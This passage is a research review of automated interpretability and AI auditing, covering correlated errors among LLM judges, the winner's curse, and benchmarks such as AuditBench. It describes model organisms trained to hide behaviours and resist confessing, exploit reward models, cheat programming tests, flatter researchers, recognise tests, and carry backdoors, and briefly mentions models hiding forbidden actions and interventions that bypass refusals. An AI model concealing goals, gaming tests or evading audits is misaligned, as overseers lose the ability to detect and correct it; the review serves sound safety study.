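Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how correlated errors are among language models that judge which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

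The correlation was 0.21 for a panel of ten weaker judges (five open-weight models with two prompts each). The usual formula for the effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives about 3.5 for this panel. This number measures how much independent information the votes contain, and doesn't mean that 3.5 judges would be as accurate as ten.

Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors independent. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). Pairs of one leading and one open-weight model had a correlation of only 0.07. But independence is not enough by itself, because weak judges make more mistakes. On the same test, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven.

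Unanimous agreement can be wrong too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings.

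Models may also share errors because they tend towards the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. This agreement was higher among more accurate models. A model used as a judge also overrated less accurate models, especially ones from its own company, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

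None of these experiments tested feature labels, and shared mistakes are less likely to affect the standard label scores. Shared mistakes are a more serious problem when one model rates another's account of a circuit by whether it seems right.

### Why striking results are more often wrong

People usually use only the accounts in a catalogue that look most important, and this can raise the share of errors. Suppose 5% of the 590 correct accounts seem to reveal something alarming, such as a hidden goal, and 20% of the 410 wrong ones do. Wrong accounts might look alarming more often because real hidden goals are rare, while a mistaken label can suggest almost anything. An auditor who reads only the alarming accounts gets about 30 correct ones and 82 wrong ones, so 74% are wrong, compared with 41% of the whole catalogue.

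A similar problem affects scores. As with circuits chosen for their high faithfulness, the best-scoring of many candidates usually looks better than it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) lists choosing the model features with the highest importance scores as an example. In the simplest case, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement as

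(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is how many standard deviations above average the best candidate is expected to score. For 1,000 candidates, κ is about 3.2.

The label scores described earlier show how large this effect could be. When van der Ben and colleagues drew new samples of active text, at most 18% of the variation in detection scores came from lasting differences between features. The average score was about 0.67. If the standard deviation were 0.10, the best of 1,000 features would score about 0.99, but its expected true score would be only 0.67 + 0.18 × 0.32 = 0.73. The average varies much less from sample to sample, so a pipeline can have a reliable average score even if most of the features it highlights scored high by chance.

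Keeping only positive results also creates errors. Suppose switching off a feature truly lowers a score by one point, and the measurement has random error with a standard deviation of one point. The measured effect will be positive about 16% of the time, and those positive results will average a gain of about half a point. A researcher who reports only gains would publish an effect in the wrong direction. Repeating the test on new data removes this bias, as long as the researcher reports the second result whatever it is.

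### Where the errors came from in one study

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on how errors divide between stages. The researchers trained language models to describe SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B, using automatic labels from Neuronpedia as the correct answers, and tested the trained models on 1,550 new features. GPT-4.1-mini scored each new description from 0 to 1 for similarity to the Neuronpedia label.

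Li and colleagues reviewed 100 descriptions that had scored 0 and looked for the source of each apparent error.

| Source | Share of the 100 cases |
|---|---|
| The Neuronpedia label was wrong, noisy or ambiguous | 43.5% |
| The explainer was wrong | 27% |
| The feature was active too rarely to describe well | 18% |
| The judge wrongly rejected the description | 11% |

In more than half of the cases, the fault was in the answer key or the judge. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The Neuronpedia label described it as technical language about computation, while the trained explainer correctly described it as marking contrasts. An independent test also suggests that the answer key was noisy. When a simulator used the descriptions to predict the features' activity, the average correlation was slightly higher with the explainer's descriptions (0.45)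 than with the Neuronpedia labels (0.43).

These percentages are shares of apparent errors, so they don't mean that 43.5% of Neuronpedia's labels are bad. With only 100 cases, the 43.5% figure could easily be off by ten percentage points. The review also could not find errors that the explainer had learned from the labels. If the explainer and the label described a feature in the same wrong way, the judge would give a high score and the case would not be among the 100.

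The study still shows how easily researchers can blame the wrong stage. Someone who looked only at the scores would have blamed the explainer for all 100 zeros. Kim and colleagues designed DECODE's staged review to separate the possible causes of failure, one feature at a time.

### Would the proposed safeguards catch these errors?

Barez and colleagues warn that an explainer can make the same systematic mistake in every feature it labels. They propose five layers of safeguards for automated interpretability.

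In the simplest approach, human experts review a random sample of the accounts, for example 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks have flagged. In the catalogue of 1,000 accounts, experts would read 50 and find about 20 wrong if they caught every error. That would give a useful estimate of the error rate, 41% give or take 14 percentage points, but about 390 wrong accounts would remain. The sample could also miss rare problems. If ten accounts contained a dangerous mistake, there is a 60% chance that the sample would include none of them. The alarming accounts need a separate review because their error rate may be much higher.

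The next layer combines consistency checks with causal ones. The pipeline generates each explanation several times, perhaps with different models, and sends inconsistent ones for review. This should catch random mistakes, but the experiments on judges suggest it will miss many mistakes that the explanations share. Causal checks, such as activation patching, are more independent because their evidence comes from the target model. They lose much of this independence if they use the same ablation as the original search.

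In adversarial testing, auditors build features or mechanisms designed to fool the pipeline, then check whether it produces the wrong explanation. Because they know the right answer, they can measure how often the pipeline fails and at which stage. But they can test only the tricks they have thought of, and a pipeline that passes these tests may still make mistakes when nothing is designed to fool it.

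Barez and colleagues also want pipelines to report confidence levels, to be tested on mechanisms with known explanations, and to give an estimated error rate with every finding. These measures address compounding errors most directly, but only if the error rate applies to whole accounts. Separate rates for each stage would leave a wide range of possible totals, like the 500 to 900 correct accounts above. Testing is also limited because few mechanisms are known, most of them are in small models, and a language model may have memorized the published ones.

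The last layer is for regulators, who should treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until it has passed a human or causal check, and re-evaluate it when the pipeline improves or developers fine-tune the target model. They should also avoid applying results beyond the conditions in which researchers validated them. These rules limit the damage from a wrong explanation but do not detect the error. One check may also be too few. If it misses 20% of errors, 12% of the "validated" explanations in the catalogue would still be wrong.

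The proposal does little about selection. In an example workflow from Barez and colleagues, the pipeline ranks features and circuits by importance before it explains them, which risks overestimating the importance of the top results (the winner's curse). People review the rankings, but requiring the top results to be measured again on new data would be more useful. People also review every other stage, which gives them a chance to catch a bad label before it becomes part of a convincing story.

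### Has anyone measured a whole pipeline?

No published study appears to have tracked errors from circuit discovery through to an audit's verdict. Arora and colleagues combined circuit tracing, grouping and labelling in one system, but they tested its outputs separately and did not measure how a mistake in one stage affected the next.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a final verdict. They trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, so they knew the correct verdicts, and gave an auditing agent various tools, including SAEs. They found that a tool can provide good evidence without helping the agent reach the right verdict. They examined how agents misuse or misread evidence, but not how many wrong verdicts began with a bad feature or label.

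Researchers could measure how errors build up from one stage to the next by adapting Singh and Pawar's method to models with planted behaviours. They would replace a correct label with a wrong one, or remove an important connection from a circuit, and count how often the verdict changed.

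## Do these tools help auditors find hidden behaviour?

An audit of a language model is a search for behaviour that its developers did not intend or do not know about, such as a tendency to deceive users or to favour one country's interests. In an ordinary audit, nobody knows what there is to find, so if the auditors find nothing, the model may be harmless or they may have missed something. Researchers therefore train a model to have a particular behaviour and test whether auditors who have not been told what it is can find it. Such a model is called a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

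This kind of test scores the final verdict instead of a single stage of the pipeline. A tool can do well on one and poorly on the other. Errors may build up from stage to stage, but an auditor can often check a hunch by talking to the model, so a tool that makes many errors may still be useful.

### Four teams and one model

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known auditing exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated scorers that developers use in training, and then trained it not to admit this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

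The successful teams used SAEs, but they also prompted the model and searched its training data. The team that failed could only send the model messages. It lacked access to both the model's internals and its training data, so the result does not show how much the SAEs added.

Exercises with people are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer cannot take part again. Later researchers have used auditing agents instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave agents a tool that turns activations into sentences. One copy of the target model describes an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate rebuilding. On the model from the 2025 exercise, agents with this tool were better at finding the root cause of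 the misbehaviour than agents without it, and they could succeed without access to the training data.

The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, one might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and check them by other methods. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in a foreign language, a finding that did not depend on the descriptions being accurate in detail.

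### AuditBench

Results from one model organism provide little evidence about auditing in general. AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues published in February 2026, has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours between them. These behaviours include giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

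Each behaviour appears in four versions of the model. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. All were then trained not to confess. The weaker form of this training taught them to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger form also taught them to avoid answers that had revealed the behaviour.

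The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model, and in most settings it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with every tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

The most successful tools were black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. Text completion makes the target model continue raw text instead of answering as an assistant. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling makes it start its answer with chosen words. Each tool came in two versions, one in which the agent wrote its own inputs and one in which a helper model wrote many varied ones. The table also includes Petri, a separate program that holds test conversations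 with the target model and summarises them.

| Tool added to chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The 58.0% is an average over models with very different results. With text completion and a helper, the agent succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits on the two groups trained on documents. The four groups are of equal size, so its average on the models trained on conversations must have been about 31%. Text completion probably works so well on the models trained on documents because it leads them to write more text like the documents they learned their behaviour from.

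Honesty steering is a white-box tool, meaning one that reads or changes the model's internals. It adds a direction to the activations that should make the model more honest. The other four white-box tools were:

- SAEs
- a second kind of steering, based on prompts that draw out confessions
- the logit lens, which shows which words the model's activations point to partway through the computation
- activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

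Averaged over four groups of models, the five white-box tools made almost no difference to auditors' success rate. Among models with the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents, but it stayed at about 34% for those trained on conversations. Among models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for those trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on conversations.

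Honesty steering accounts for much of this poor average. The other four tools average a gain of about three points overall, and about 11 points in the group where white-box tools did best. Most of that gain came from activation oracles and the second kind of steering. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

SAEs helped substantially in one case. Some models express scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. In 16 audits of one such model, the agent found this behaviour once with chat alone, eight times with SAEs and 14 times with activation oracles. The SAEs helped because active features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy.

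This model was also one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools. All 12 had the weaker training against confessing, so tuning the tools on them may explain part of the difference between the groups.

### Why good evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that several tools produced informative output when tested separately but did not make the agent more successful. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

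Agents often fail to use a tool properly. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion without a helper model, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefilling, they often made the target model begin its reply with words it would probably have said anyway. The helper model mostly solves this problem by doing the work for the agent.

Noisy output can also distract an agent from a better approach. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they did not have, and agents spent their time investigating the confessions. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target model only about a third as often as agents without them. They found deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without the summaries, but found concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

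Finally, an agent may have the right evidence and not see what it means. One group of models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAEs showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which is a good clue. In response, the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

A better agent might overcome all three problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model that others have since surpassed, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow. More accurate labels would help with the noise, but they wouldn't help an agent that never uses the tools.

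### Agents that read attribution graphs

None of AuditBench's tools searched for circuits or built attribution graphs, so its results are only indirect evidence about circuit discovery. A graph made of labelled features would share some of the SAEs' problems and give the agent even more to read. But a graph could narrow the list to features that contributed to one suspicious answer, whereas AuditBench's SAE tool listed the most active features at each position on 50 general prompts, whether or not they affected the answer.

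*Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses a group of AI agents to answer plain-language questions about a target model, such as whether irrelevant cues are driving a prediction. The agents follow connections through an attribution graph over several steps and can use other tools, for example to strengthen or weaken a feature. They need no extra training because a written prompt and a set of tools define each task.

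Two of the three tests resemble parts of an audit. In one, the agents examined the circuit behind a probe's predictions and looked for spurious features, which are cues that correlate with the right answer but should not decide it. For instance, a probe that predicts people's professions might rely on their gender. In the other, the agents tried to extract hidden knowledge from "taboo" models, which have learned not to reveal a particular word. The third test used interventions to get past a model's refusals.

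On all three tasks, Circuit Oracle matched or beat task-specific methods that did not use the graph. This is the most direct evidence that agents can get useful information from attribution graphs. It is weaker evidence that the graphs' edges are correct, since the agents could succeed by reading only the feature labels. Giving the agents the same features with shuffled edges would test this. The tasks are also narrower than an audit, because the agents know what kind of thing to look for. In an open search, they would also be limited by what the graphs leave out, such as an explanation of attention.

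Auditors may also be able to use the model's own neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model (one that has had further training) with the same neuron in the original. They report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Some of the models they studied had backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. This comparison needs a copy of the model from before it learned the behaviour. Developers may have one, but outside auditors often will not.

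### Models with clinical biases

AuditBench's behaviours are rather artificial. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace tried something closer to a fault that a medical model might pick up in training. They gave each version of Llama 3.1 8B one of three biases on multiple-choice medical questions: towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, towards aggressive treatment for young patients, or towards low doses for Asian patients.

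The agent, Gemma 4 31B, audited 163 models that reliably showed their planted bias, three times each. It began each audit with ten of the model's answers to questions where the bias could appear. It then had 15 turns to investigate, and using a white-box tool took two of them. Another model scored the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the planted bias.

The tools were SAEs, honesty steering and the Jacobian lens, which is similar to the logit lens but estimates how later layers will transform an activation. The researchers relabelled the SAE features using clinical texts, because a general label might not describe what a feature does in a medical question.

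All three tools helped the agent identify the racial bias, which was also the bias it identified best overall. On age, the hardest of the three biases, steering lowered the average score by 0.21 points. Without white-box tools, the agent did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.79). These results do not show that tools that look inside a model help when its written reasoning leaves the bias out, which is when they should be most valuable.

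The SAEs did better here than in AuditBench, at least on race. But the agent had far fewer possibilities to consider, because it knew it was looking for a biased pattern in clinical reasoning and started with relevant examples.

### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal signals, while a behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out. Their models also inherited any odd behaviours Llama already had, and an agent might report these without getting credit.

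How researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how often auditors find it. AuditBench uses the same 14 behaviours in each group of models, but average success across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for those trained on conversations with the stronger version. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) also found that results from interpretability tools depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the model organism.

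Planting a behaviour can also damage the model, which may make the behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 earlier models that had each learned a secret rule for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. These models scored about 86% as well as the original model on ordinary conversation. The researchers largely repaired the damage by retraining the models on pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

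The same pattern appeared in 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The better a model did on a test of general knowledge, the more the logit lens revealed about its planted quirk (a rank correlation of 0.76). In the clinical models, the Jacobian lens revealed more about the racial bias when medical accuracy was higher, but less about the gender bias when the model was better at conversation. These are all correlations, so something else about the training may explain them.

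Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend mixing the trained model's weights with the original's:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

In one model with the age bias, a mixture with q = 0.8 showed the bias about as often as the fully trained model did, and moving towards the original weights restored the model's other abilities. Mixing the weights makes a model organism more like an ordinary model in general, but it does not make the planted behaviour more like a natural one, which may have developed alongside many of the model's other behaviours.

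Faults that arise naturally provide a partial check. Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers were one such fault, and the researchers could confirm the explanation in the training data. But they chose to publish that case after the investigation had succeeded, so we cannot estimate from such examples how often the tools miss something.

### False alarms and missed behaviour

Every target model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often the agent finds one, but not how often it would report one in a model that has none. It also does not penalise wrong guesses, so an audit with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success.

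False alarms matter because most real models may not have the behaviour an auditor is worried about. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models have a dangerous hidden behaviour. An agent finds it in 58% of them and also raises a false alarm on 10% of the others (the 10% is an invented figure). It flags about 12 dangerous models and 98 harmless ones, so about 11% of its alarms are right. It passes the other 890 models, of which about eight are dangerous. A clean audit therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 0.9%, which is useful but far from a guarantee.

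Whether 11% is good enough depends on how the developer responds to an alarm. If checking an alarm costs $1,000 of staff time and catching a real problem saves $1 million, alarms are worth checking even if only one in 500 is right. If the developer instead retrains the model after every alarm, at $500,000 each time, more than half of the alarms have to be right. A mislabelled feature does little harm if it is only a lead that someone will test, but much more if it is the main evidence against a model.

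Repeating an audit can reduce the number of missed behaviours. An agent that finds a behaviour in half of its audits, as the agent with SAEs did for scepticism about AI regulation, has a 94% chance of finding it at least once in four independent audits (1 − 0.5⁴), but the auditors would then have 40 guesses to check. If the agent almost never finds the behaviour, repetition does not help much and auditors need a different tool. In AuditBench, no white-box tool helped the agent discover the models that praise only Anthropic researchers. User sampling with a helper revealed this behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another, because the target models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

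### What two laboratories now prioritise

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. They now choose practical tasks that show whether a method helps, and try simple methods first.

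Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found this direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better.

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda, whose team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, said that they are good at suggesting explanations nobody expected, but do worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. By this account, SAEs should do well in an audit for unknown behaviour, so their small benefit in AuditBench is somewhat disappointing.

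Nanda and colleagues raise problems of accuracy, including the persistent approximation error of trained dictionaries and the way models compensate for damaged parts, which makes ablation experiments harder to interpret. But they made SAEs a lower priority because the benefits did not seem to justify the field's investment, and they say explicitly that ambitious reverse-engineering is not useless and need not stop. They don't estimate how often circuits are wrong.

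Anthropic described a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. In the year before the update, the team turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies models at other levels of abstraction.

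Monitoring activations directly has become more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Investigators also need to find out why Claude and other systems have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

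Lindsey presents these as reasons to work on different problems, not as a judgement on how accurate attribution graphs are. Anthropic's researchers were still using the graphs in 2026, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included them among the independent checks on their written descriptions of activations.
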